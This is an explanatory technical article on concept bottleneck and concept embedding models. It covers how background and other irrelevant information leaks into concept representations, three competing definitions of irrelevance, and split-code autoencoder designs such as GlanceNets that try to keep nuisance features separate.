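# Separating concept-relevant from irrelevant features in concept embeddings

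## Concept models and how irrelevant information enters them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts properties people have named beforehand, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the label from those properties alone. A user can see why the model classified a photograph as a crow, and can correct a property it got wrong. But the model's internal representation of "black wing" often contains more than the wing's colour. It can also include information about the branch under the bird, the light and the sea behind it. Researchers call variation that the concept labels do not describe "nuisance", and several training methods now try to keep it separate from the concept.

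### One bird and its 112 concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their two test cases was the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 312 annotated visual attributes. They kept 112 of these attributes as binary concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that they dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species because a network sees too few positive examples to learn them. The annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues also took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph gets the label "black wing". A concept label therefore describes the species and may be false of a particular photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck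 Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the vote also introduces artefacts.

A network g turns the pixels x of a crow photograph into 112 numbers, one per concept. It might give "black bill" a probability of 0.97 but "black wing" only 0.1, because the sun has bleached the wing. A second function f, which is a single linear layer for the bird dataset CUB, turns the 112 numbers into scores for the 200 species. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect it only through those numbers. A birdwatcher who spots the mistake can change the value for "black wing" to "true" and run f again, which is called an intervention. On CUB, Koh and colleagues corrected all the wing colours together, and only when the wing was visible. Since f usually took raw scores (logits) as input instead of probabilities, they used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "true" and the 5th for "false".

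There are three ways to train the pair. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and trains f on the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once, on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test birds and the joint model 20%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network without concept supervision. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage to its freedom to adjust the concepts to help predict the label. That freedom may produce better concept detectors, but it also allows information unrelated to the concepts to enter them.

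### From a number to a vector

A short list of concepts rarely contains everything the label depends on, and a strict bottleneck then costs accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, responded by giving each concept a vector, called a concept embedding. In their concept embedding model (CEM), a network first computes a shared feature vector from the image. For each concept k, two small layers turn those features into two vectors of m numbers each: cₖ⁺, for the case that the concept is present, and cₖ⁻, for the case that it is absent. A scoring function takes both and outputs the probability pₖ that the concept is present. The embedding is the mixture

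cₖ = pₖ cₖ⁺ + (1 − pₖ) cₖ⁻

and the label classifier receives all these mixtures side by side. To intervene on the bleached wing, the user changes pₖ from 0.1 to 1, and the classifier receives cₖ⁺ in place of a blend that was nine-tenths cₖ⁻. During training the model also meets random interventions of this kind, so that the classifier learns to respond to them.

A single probability can only express how likely a photograph is to show a black wing. A vector can also encode the shade of black, its gloss, or whether the wing is open or folded. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conjectured that embeddings get around the bottleneck by preserving more information from the input, which they considered an advantage of the model. But a vector can also encode irrelevant information, such as the sky in the background.

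### Why training does not keep the background out

The concept loss depends only on pₖ and the concept label. In a CEM, pₖ is the sigmoid of one weighted sum of the 2m numbers in the two vectors. The vectors can therefore vary in 2m − 1 independent directions without changing pₖ, and a network can store information about the rest of the photograph in those directions without increasing the concept loss. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point with two terms from statistics. Training makes each representation *sufficient*, which means that one can recover the concept from it, but does not make it *minimal*, which would mean that it contains nothing more. In the extreme case, a representation that stores the entire image can still minimize the concept loss.

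The label loss encourages concept representations to encode irrelevant information. In a CEM, as in a jointly trained CBM, label errors also update the concept representations, so encoding anything that helps tell species apart lowers the loss. If gulls mostly appear over water in the training photographs, encoding water helps predict the species. This effect is strongest when the concepts do not fully determine the label. A CBM assumes that the image adds no information about the label once the concepts are known, but Almudévar and colleagues observe that this assumption typically fails in real data.

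Besides the label loss, correlations in the training set also contribute to the problem. When a background often appears with a concept, it helps to predict that concept. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies such correlations as the reason CEM embeddings absorb irrelevant features. The majority vote on CUB probably makes this worse. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a trunk is still labelled "black wing", and a network can match that label only by using another cue, such as the bill or the woodland.

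The usual measure here is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. A yes-or-no concept holds at most one bit, so a representation of only the concept could provide at most one bit about the photograph, however long the vector. Part of that bit may properly concern the background. For example, if black-winged birds favour forests, the true label already provides some information about trees.

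For this reason, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage by comparing learned concepts with their true labels. Learned concepts leak about the task when they share more mutual information with the class label than the true concepts do. They leak about one another when a learned concept carries more information about the other concepts than its true label would. Neither measure captures a background that predicts no class label and no other concept. Almudévar and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any input information that cannot be attributed to the chosen concepts, which includes backgrounds of every kind.

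### The digit experiment of 2021

The concern goes back to two papers. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the concept predictions of CBMs encode more than the concepts, and suspected that joint training was the cause. If so, training the concept network without the task would prevent the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested that remedy in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* and found that it fails.

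They used the handwritten digits in MNIST and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, on a subset with equal numbers of each and no 4s or 5s. They trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two concept probabilities. Both concepts are false for every digit in the subset, so the true labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even, and a classifier using them could only guess, at 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, describe the set-up slightly differently, with the concept network trained only on 4s and 5s and applied to the other digits afterwards. In both versions, the predicted concept probabilities help to separate odd digits from even ones, although neither concept is true of any test image.

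This happens because the probability a network assigns to an image being a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance differs between digits. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores with each image's position on the first principal component, the main axis along which the images vary. Position on that axis had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score. The axis alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

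Concept probabilities can carry extra information even when the concepts are meaningless. In a second test, on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, the concepts were random cuts through pixel space. With one such concept, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no values raised accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 3.4 percentage points. With 100 concepts, it raised accuracy by 14 points, to 92%.

Another of their experiments tests the idea of giving irrelevant or missing information its own unit. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task in which the label depends on three independent binary concepts, and supervised only two of them. A jointly trained CBM with just those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999 (1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance), while a network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The CBM did better because information about the third concept had leaked into the other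 two. They then added an unsupervised unit to hold the third concept. This unit did not reliably learn the concept, predicting it with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and the two supervised units still leaked. Adding a unit is evidently not enough to draw information out of the concepts. Decorrelating the representations did not stop the leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still share a good deal of mutual information.

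The digit experiment shows that concept scores carry incidental information even when the label plays no part in training them, but it does not measure how much background a bird model stores. Digit images have no scenery, and the information that leaked was the shape of the digit. Marconato and colleagues also interpret the result as a case of domain shift, in which a concept network has to score kinds of image it never learned about, and they propose detecting and rejecting such images. The current view of leakage is broader than that of either 2021 paper. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, describes leakage as concept activations encoding unintended input signals, so that the label still depends on the image after accounting for the concepts. The survey adds that the field has no standard protocol for measuring leakage.

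### What leakage costs

Leakage does not directly lower accuracy, so it easily goes unnoticed. Its damage appears first in the model's explanations. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team inside the concept "young". A user who inspects the decision will wrongly conclude that age drove it.

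Irrelevant information also interferes with interventions. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers this, and joint training can encode it in the activation for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also alters the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade. Koh and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their other test case, grading arthritis in knee X-rays. In most of their models, correcting just two concepts cut the error substantially, but in a joint model with a very small weight on the concept loss, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased it.

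Irrelevant information can also survive an intervention in a CEM. In a CBM, an intervention replaces the concept's number with a fixed value, which removes any other information the number carried. Under the CEM's formula, an intervention only selects cₖ⁺ or cₖ⁻, and the network has computed both from the same photograph. If cₖ⁺ contains information about the sea, that information remains after the intervention.

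Irrelevant information also causes errors when backgrounds change. To study this, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. During training, each species had one type of scene. At test time they shuffled the pairing, so a species always seen against the sky in training might appear on a grassy plain.

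The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the three kinds of CBM misclassified between 48% and 50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to many species sharing each concept, so that the concept appears against many backgrounds in training. The CBMs still made at least twice as many errors as on the original CUB. The independent model's concept error rose from 3.4% to 7.2%, or from roughly four wrong attributes per bird to eight, although its concept network never received any signal from the species labels. Some of that rise may come from the cutting and pasting, since Koh and colleagues report no result for birds pasted onto their familiar scenes, which would show its effect separately. CEMs have a related weakness. Cai and colleagues found that a CEM's embeddings for the same bird varied considerably when its background changed.

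## Deciding what a concept embedding should leave out

Before training a model to keep irrelevant information out of a concept embedding, researchers have to decide what counts as irrelevant. They use at least three definitions, which conflict even in ordinary cases. A model can therefore satisfy the definition behind its training objective and still store information its users would call irrelevant.

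### Three definitions of "irrelevant"

The strictest is a label-only definition: an embedding should carry its concept's label and nothing else. Almudévar and colleagues write this as

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

where X is the photograph, Cⱼ the true label of concept j, and Zⱼ the concept's embedding. The left-hand side is the information that the embedding gives about the photograph to someone who already knows the label. It is zero exactly when the embedding has the same distribution for every photograph with the same label. For a yes-or-no concept, and a network that adds no random noise, this leaves only two possible vectors in the whole dataset, one for "black wing" and one for "no black wing". Even the network's doubt about a half-hidden wing has to go, because doubt varies from photograph to photograph. Variation of that kind is what gave away odd and even digits in the experiment of 2021.

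The background-swap definition starts from a test on the image. Keep the bird, change the scene behind it, and count as irrelevant anything in the embedding that changes. Cai and colleagues ran this test on CEMs by comparing the embeddings of CUB photographs with those of their TravelingBirds counterparts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a general form of the idea, called content-style separation. They divide the causes of an image into content and style, and require the representation of the content to stay the same whatever happens to the style. With the bird as content and the background as style, the condition is

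p(Zⱼ | do(bird, background)) = p(Zⱼ | do(bird, other background))

for every bird and every pair of backgrounds. The "do" marks values that somebody sets deliberately, as opposed to values that happen to occur together in the data. Gulls and water may go together in every training photograph, but an experimenter can still paste a gull onto a car park.

Under the class-based definition, a feature N is irrelevant if it does not help to predict the class Y, or I(N; Y) = 0. Cai and colleagues build this into their training objective, which uses an adversary to remove information about the species from the nuisance code. However, a feature can be useless alone and decisive in combination. In a toy task from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, neither helps to predict the label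 by itself, yet together they determine it. For features outside the concept list, one can instead test whether N helps to predict Y once the concepts C are known, or whether I(N; Y | C) > 0. This test can give a different result from the first. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat CUB's 112 concepts as a complete description of the species. On that assumption, water adds nothing once all the concepts are known, even though an adversary could still use water alone to guess "gull".

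### Four test cases

The table applies the three definitions to four things that an embedding might contain, using I(N; Y) = 0 for the class-based one.

| Content of the embedding | Label-only | Background-swap | Class-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade of yellow, in "yellow belly" | Leave out | May stay | May stay if the shade differs between species |
| Water behind a gull, in "white wing" | Leave out | Leave out | May stay if water helps to predict the species |
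| Black back, in "black head" | Leave out, except what a black head already implies | May stay | May stay if it helps to predict the species |
| Sea, in the listed concept "ocean" | Keep the yes-or-no answer only | Leave out | May stay if it helps to predict the animal |

Many birds with black heads also have black backs, and Cai and colleagues use this pair to criticise methods that force the embeddings of different concepts to be orthogonal or independent. The label-only definition allows for this correlation, because the "black head" embedding may reveal as much about the back as the label "black head" does. The background-swap definition doesn't rule out a network that computes "black head" entirely from the back. Such a network could pass every background swap and would fail only on birds where only the head or only the back is black.

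The "ocean" case comes from Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a dataset of animal photographs with 85 attributes, some of which are habitats. If "ocean" means that the photograph shows the sea, changing the background changes the correct answer and should change the embedding. If it means that the animal lives in the sea, a whale in an aquarium still counts, and the embedding should stay the same even though most of the visible evidence is gone. AwA2 assigns its attributes to whole species, which fits the second meaning. On either reading, the sea is evidence for "ocean" but should be ignored for "flippers", so one has to decide what is irrelevant for each concept separately, not once for the whole picture.

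### Losing the detail inside a concept

The shade of yellow is the hardest case for the label-only definition. That definition leaves each embedding with at most one bit of information, which defeats the purpose of using a vector.

There is good evidence that CEMs store more in a concept's embedding than its label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the embeddings of "has white wings" on CUB and found two clear clusters, for present and absent, with smaller clusters of same-species birds inside each. They also trained a CEM on only 28 of the 112 concepts and predicted the other 84 from its embeddings with a simple linear model, which was right 94.3% of the time on average. They count this as a strength, but by the label-only definition, any accuracy beyond what the 28 labels allow is leakage.

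Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, extracted the detail by splitting a trained CEM's embeddings into those where the model predicted the concept was present and those where it predicted it was absent, then training a sparse autoencoder on each group. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its input from a few active features out of a large set, and each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept. For example, a CEM trained only on the label "contains vegetables" may distinguish onions from carrots. Embeddings that satisfied the label-only definition would not contain such sub-concepts. Models trained on the discovered sub-concepts predicted matching human labels, which the original CEM was not trained on, with an average AUC of 0.85 on CUB and 0.88 on AwA2. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include only sub-concepts that matched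 a human label with an AUC above 0.7. In a study with 20 participants on ImageNet, people agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 55% of cases, against 1% for random images. *Digging Deeper* (2026) looks for further levels below these sub-concepts.

None of this shows that all the extra information is harmless detail. Birds of one species share a habitat as well as a shade of white, so clusters by species could come from either. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs tolerate a few incorrect interventions better than ordinary CBMs do, and suggest that even the wrong embedding carries useful information about the class. This information protects a user who makes a mistake, but it also reduces how much the user's correction controls the prediction.

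### Backgrounds that predict the class

The class-based definition wrongly counts the water behind a gull as relevant, because the background predicts the species in the TravelingBirds training set. An objective that removes class information from the nuisance code therefore gives the model no incentive to put the background there. Cai and colleagues say that their adversary forces signals related to classification into the concept embeddings, and a predictive background is one of those signals. Their class-based training objective and their background-swap test agree on what is irrelevant only if the background doesn't predict the species.

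It is therefore useful to distinguish, as Almudévar and colleagues do, nuisances that help to predict the label alongside the concepts from nuisances that are independent of the label. In their experiment on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the task was to name an object's shape. Floor and wall colour were the label-relevant nuisances, and scene orientation was label-irrelevant.

Discarding nuisance factors that are irrelevant to the label should not reduce accuracy, but networks do not reliably discard them on their own. On Shapes3D, a CEM's embeddings removed about 41% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the concept labels revealed. That is nearly as much as in an ordinary network with no concepts (43%) and about twice as much as in a CBM (21%).

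One option for label-relevant nuisances is to discard them and accept lower accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues did this with a loss that compresses each concept towards its label. At the loss's strongest setting, accuracy on Shapes3D fell to 30%, from 100% for a CBM. Accuracy fell less on CUB, from 77.6% to 73.5%, and on AwA2, from 91.1% to 88.7%. The difference reflects how well the chosen concepts predict the label. On Shapes3D they predict it poorly, and two other models that pass only concept predictions to the classifier also scored about 30%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop is not a defect, because the lost accuracy had come from information that the concepts did not contain.

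The other option is a separate channel. As future work, they propose an extra code for label-relevant nuisances, which the classifier can read alongside the concepts. This should preserve accuracy and keep the nuisances out of the concepts, but the classifier may come to rely on the extra code. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts had little effect on accuracy in models with unsupervised units beside the concepts. Marconato and colleagues are stricter in *GlanceNets*, where the extra code only helps reconstruct the image and the classifier never receives it, so the nuisance information is still discarded for prediction.

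The better option depends on why the nuisance predicts the label. Whether a cancer has spread is a real reason to change the treatment, so a model without a concept for it should probably have another way to use it. Water predicts gulls only as long as people photograph gulls at sea. Mutual information cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it measures how often things occur together in the training data, not whether they will continue to.

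### Interpretability as alignment

Marconato, Passerini and Teso argue that a representation is interpretable to a person if it aligns with the concepts that person already uses. For example, a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but it means nothing to the patient.

They make this precise with a thought experiment. Imagine a user with a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, and a display of the model's internal variables. The user turns the knob for "size" and watches what moves. If they can tell which variable corresponds to size, they can give it that name. Marconato and colleagues set two conditions for this to work:

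- Each variable follows one concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, the variable does not change, even if someone forces every other factor in the image to change.
- The variable moves in a consistent direction. As the concept increases, the variable's average value always rises or always falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second makes alignment stricter, and *GlanceNets* already included a version of it. Without the second condition, a variable could respond only to a bird's size but scramble the scale, giving tiny and huge birds neighbouring values and placing medium ones elsewhere. Such a variable would contain no background information, but nobody could interpret it.

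Alignment also differs from statistical independence because two disentangled concepts can still be correlated if something else causes both. Black heads and black backs go together because some species have both, but someone could repaint the back in an image editor without touching the head. An aligned "black head" variable would not change, though it would still be correlated with "black back" across the dataset. A penalty that forces the two to be independent would damage an accurate representation. The same is true of a concept and a nuisance code if the concept and the background occur together in the data.

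Alignment also rules out a form of leakage. Marconato and colleagues take a label that depends only on factors the concepts should exclude, and measure leakage as how much better a classifier can predict that label with the concepts than without them. They prove that this advantage is zero if the representation separates content from style, which an aligned representation does.

The block-wise version is the useful one for embeddings. In it, a group of variables corresponds to a group of human concepts, and mixing within a group is acceptable if the user can still follow it. "Yellow belly" and its shade could therefore share an embedding, but water could not share it with them. Marconato and colleagues give "nose shape" and "sky colour" as a pair that does not belong together. This criterion is closer to what people want from an embedding than any of the three definitions above, but it is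 harder to turn into a loss. What a user can follow is a psychological question that may take a user study to settle, and Marconato and colleagues knew of no metric suited to concepts that depend on one another. However, they say that approximate alignment is often enough, and that it is needed only for concepts that appear in explanations.

### Questions to settle before choosing a method

- Does the user want detail within a concept? If so, a label-only objective is too strict, unless the details get labels of their own.
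- What do the labels describe? Since CUB's labels describe species, a label-only objective pushes a photograph with a hidden wing towards the same embedding as one where the wing is in full view.
- Is any part of the background itself a concept? A background-swap test has to treat such concepts separately.
- Do the concepts determine the class? If they do not, someone has to decide whether the classifier may use the remaining information, and through which channel.
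- Will the backgrounds that predict the class in training still predict it in use? If this is doubtful, a class-based objective is a poor choice, and so is a side channel that carries the background to the classifier.

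## Splitting the code and reconstructing the input

A model can more easily keep the background out of a concept embedding if it can store the background elsewhere. The most direct way is to split the model's internal representation into two parts, one for the concepts and one for everything else in the picture, and train the model to reconstruct the picture from both.

### The design, step by step

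Take a photograph x of a crow on a branch. An encoder network turns the pixels into a shared feature vector, and separate layers turn that vector into two outputs. One is the concept code c, which contains an embedding for each named concept. The other is the nuisance code n, a vector with no labels of its own. A classifier f predicts the species from c alone. A decoder D receives c and n together and tries to rebuild the photograph. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

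L = L_label(f(c), y) + λ₁ L_concept(c) + λ₂ ‖x − D(c, n)‖²

The last term is the reconstruction loss, here the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Of the three terms, only this one trains the layers that produce n. The decoder needs information about the branch to reconstruct it, and ideally n will carry that information. Most versions add a penalty for dependence between c and n to keep the two codes from storing the same information.

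After training, a user can throw away the decoder and the nuisance code, because the species prediction depends on neither. Correcting "black wing" works as it does in any other concept model.

### Where the design comes from

Splitting the code is an older idea than concept bottleneck models. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2014 autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from it) in which one part of the code represented the class and the other part represented the nuisance factors.

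Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018) developed a fuller version for face recognition, where a system should identify a person whatever the pose, lighting or background. In *Exploring Disentangled Feature Representation Beyond Face Identification*, they used 4 million photographs of 80,000 people to train an encoder that outputs two codes of 256 numbers each. One classifier predicts who the person is from the "identity-distilled" code. A second classifier tries to do the same from the "identity-dispelled" code, and the encoder learns to make that classifier's answer uninformative.

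These losses put identity into one code and take it out of the other, but they don't guarantee that the two codes together keep the rest of the image, so Liu and colleagues added a decoder. They go too far in claiming that the reconstruction loss forces the identity-dispelled code to encode everything unrelated to identity, because the identity-distilled code could encode some of that information instead.

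Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, closed this gap. They split the representation into a predictive code z_p and a nuisance code z_n, and stated the goal in terms of mutual information:

maximise α I(z_p; y) + I(x; z_p, z_n)

subject to I(z_p; x) ≤ I_c and I(z_p; z_n) = 0

The objective maximises two terms, one for predicting the target y from z_p and one for rebuilding the input x from both codes. The constraint I(z_p; z_n) = 0 makes the codes independent, and a second constraint caps the total information that z_p may carry about the input. In a concept model, the concept labels replace y. The cap is needed even when the codes are independent, as a very small example shows.

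### An image made of two bits

Suppose two independent fair coin flips determine an image of a bird. One sets the concept C, which is whether the bird has a black wing, and the other sets the background B, which is whether the bird is in a forest or over the sea. The four possible images are equally likely, so each contains two bits of information. The table lists four ways an encoder can divide those bits between the codes, where "constant" means a code that is the same for every image.

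| Concept code | Nuisance code | Concept loss | Reconstruction | Independence of the codes | Background in the concept code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | Zero | Perfect | Yes | None |
| C, B | B | Zero | Perfect | No, they share 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C, B | constant | Zero | Perfect | Yes | 1 bit |
| C | constant | Zero | Fails, B is missing | Yes | None |

The pair (C | B) is the intended solution. Independence rules out (C,B | B), and reconstruction rules out (C | constant). But (C,B | constant) passes all three tests even though its concept code contains the whole background. Its independence penalty is zero because a constant nuisance code is independent of everything.

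An identity that Jaiswal and colleagues derive shows why this happens. For codes computed from the image alone,

I(c; n) = I(c; x) + I(n; x) − I(x; c, n)

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term 2 bits, and independence makes the left-hand side zero, so the information in c and the information in n must add up to 2 bits. The concept loss requires at least one of those bits to be in c. The other bit can be in c or n, and both cases satisfy the three conditions equally well.

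Reconstruction ensures that the codes together contain all the information in the input, but it does not determine which code holds the background, so the concept code also needs a limit. Capping I(c; x) at one bit rules out (C,B | constant), because the concept alone uses the full bit.

Even with the cap, the nuisance code could record whether B and C are equal instead of recording B itself. This value is independent of C and, together with C, still determines the image. Szabó and colleagues call this problem the reference ambiguity. In their example, a model stores the camera's viewing angle but mirrors the scale for one of two car types. The concept code still contains no nuisance information in such cases, so the ambiguity does not harm a classifier. It is a problem for image editing, however, because moving a nuisance code from a black-winged bird to a white-winged one would replace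 the forest with the sea.

### Which code takes the background in practice

A real concept code can hold far more than two bits. Szabó and colleagues found that a reconstruction constraint can fail to separate factors when the codes have too many dimensions. *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them* (2017) calls this failure a shortcut, in which the encoder and decoder use one part of the code for the whole image and ignore the rest. Both works add training objectives to prevent it. For instance, Szabó and colleagues build an image from one picture's car type and another picture's viewpoint, then train a discriminator to detect pairs containing such composites. The decoder can fool the discriminator only if it takes the car type from the code meant for it.

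When the background predicts the class, training tends to put it in the wrong code, the one the classifier reads. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) shows this with celebrity photographs that contain a small blue patch as an artificial clue to the label. The model has two codes. The classifier reads only one, while the decoder uses both. The patch ended up largely in the classifier's code, and most of the remaining image went into the other. When the experimenters fixed the classifier's code and sampled the other, every rebuilt image contained the patch. When they did the reverse, the images closely resembled the original, but only some contained the patch. *Chroma-VAE* is designed to isolate the clue this way. In a bird model with the same structure, the sea behind a gull would be the equivalent of the patch.

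Jaiswal and colleagues' experiments suggest how much each part of the design contributes. They trained models to recognise rotated digits, faces and chairs without nuisance labels, then trained small networks to predict the nuisance from the predictive code. If the code is clean, these networks should do no better than chance. They also tested a version that has only the cap on the predictive code. The table compares it with their best full model, which adds a nuisance code, a decoder and a penalty on dependence between the codes, and with their 2018 method, which limits the predictive code only indirectly. The 2018 method adds noise to the predictive code before the decoder receives it, which makes the nuisance code more reliable for reconstruction.

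| Measurement | 2018 method | Cap only | Full model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a digit's rotation from the predictive code | 34% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Guessing the lighting of a face | 61% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Guessing the pose of a face | 32% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Guessing a chair's orientation | 34% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Recognising the person | 82% | 83% | 87% | |
| Recognising the chair | 74% | 84% | 88% | |

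The cap alone reduced prediction of every nuisance to chance. Adding the nuisance code, the decoder and the independence penalty improved recognition by four percentage points on both faces and chairs. Jaiswal and colleagues expected such a gain, arguing that an encoder under a tight limit has trouble discarding only the nuisance, and that learning to separate the factors helps it retain more of what predicts the target.

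These conditions are favourable because the nuisance factors did not help predict the target. Jaiswal and colleagues note that without nuisance labels, a method cannot recognise and remove a factor that is spuriously correlated with the target.

### What reconstruction guarantees about the concepts

Perfect reconstruction does prevent an encoder from giving different combinations of concepts the same code. If "black wing, hooked beak" and "black wing, straight beak" shared a code, no decoder could reconstruct both birds correctly. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) formalizes this. A decoder given only the concepts cannot rebuild an image that also depends on style, so the model needs extra style variables. With these variables, a model that reconstructs perfectly must map every combination of true concepts in the data to a different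 combination of learned ones.

This still leaves many possible mappings. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, and there are 4! = 24 ways to match them one to one, including those that swap or invert the concepts. Picking out the correct one requires concept labels.

The result also assumes that the encoder and decoder process concepts and style independently, so it takes their separation for granted. Without that assumption, the style variables could distinguish the two beaks even if their concept codes were the same. The theorem therefore supports reconstructing the input once the codes are separate, but it gives no reason to expect reconstruction to separate them.

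### Variational autoencoders

GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2022, apply the split code to concept models. They are a kind of variational autoencoder (VAE), which differs from an ordinary autoencoder in that each image gets a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance. The model draws a random value from the corresponding bell curve, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from these random values. Training maximises

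E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

q(z | x) is the cloud for image x, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution such as a standard bell curve. The expectation E averages over random draws from the cloud. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from the prior. With β = 1, the expression is the evidence lower bound, a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

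Without the KL term, the encoder could shrink every cloud to a point and store any amount of detail. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is at least as large as the mutual information between the image and the code, so penalizing it limits how much the code can store about the image. This is the kind of limit needed in the two-bit example, but whether it limits the right code depends on how the model applies it.

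### How a GlanceNet works

A GlanceNet divides the VAE's code z into concepts z_J and what Marconato and colleagues call opaque factors. Each concept is a single number, not a vector as in a CEM. The classifier is one linear layer that receives only the concepts, while the decoder receives everything. For an image x with class y and concept annotations g, the model maximises

E[log p(x | z) + λ log p(y | z_J) − γ Ω(z_J, g)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y))

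- log p(x | z) is the reconstruction term, which involves the concepts and the opaque factors.
- log p(y | z_J) rewards predicting the class from the concepts alone.
- Ω is a cross-entropy loss that penalises concept values for differing from their annotations. The annotations may cover only some of the images, or come from a separate dataset.
- The KL term pulls each image's cloud towards a prototype for its class. The prior p(z | y) has one bell-shaped component per class, and the model learns its position along with everything else.

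The weights λ, γ and β set the balance. Marconato and colleagues found that β close to 1 gave the best alignment, and attributed this to the concept annotations, which an ordinary VAE lacks. They supervise the concepts because disentanglement is impossible without any supervision, according to an earlier theorem they cite.

This objective does limit the concept code, but the KL term is poorly suited to keeping backgrounds out of it, for two reasons. The term penalizes information equally across all of z, so a bit of background adds the same penalty in the opaque factors as in the concepts. Each class also has its own prior, so the term penalizes only information beyond the class. If every gull in the training set is over water, encoding the water adds no information beyond "gull" and can add no penalty.

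Ω probably contributes more of the pressure. For a concept with a continuous scale, such as size, the loss is lowest at exactly one value of the number encoding the concept, so any trace of the background in that number raises the loss. The loss constrains a yes-or-no concept, such as black wings, less tightly because it keeps falling as the number grows more extreme, so the number can still vary among black-winged birds.

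### Better alignment, mostly without opaque factors

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with CBMs on three datasets:

- dSprites consists of small black-and-white images of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position.
- MPI3D shows coloured objects held by a robotic arm, with varying camera height and background colour.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. Marconato and colleagues used ten of its 40 attributes, chosen because CBMs can fit them well.

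They varied the share of training images with concept annotations from 1% to 100%, in five steps per dataset.

Their measure of alignment uses a linear model that predicts the true factors from the learned concepts. A learned concept gets the top score of 1 if it helps predict only one factor, and 0 if its weights are spread evenly over all the factors. The overall score is an average that counts influential concepts more heavily.

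GlanceNets were better aligned than CBMs in 13 of the 15 settings and comparably accurate in 14. On dSprites and MPI3D, they were better aligned at every level of annotation, by up to 15% on dSprites and by at least 8% on MPI3D. On CelebA, they were better aligned when at least a quarter of the images were annotated, and the gap was almost 8% with full annotation. With 10% annotated, they were slightly less aligned than CBMs, and with 1% both models did poorly.

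However, these models had exactly as many latent numbers as annotated factors, so they had no opaque factors. The 13 wins support the rest of the method (the decoder, the KL term and the class prototypes) but don't test the split. The alignment score also detects only mixtures of annotated factors. A CelebA concept could store the wall behind the celebrity without lowering its score, because walls aren't annotated.

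A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the split. On CelebA, Marconato and colleagues raised the number of latent values from 10 to 20 while supervising only the original ten, and alignment improved. A version with 40 reached particularly high alignment, but it also penalized dependence among the latent values, so the extra values may not fully explain the result. These results suggest that giving unannotated variation its own latent values helps the concepts separate more cleanly from one another.

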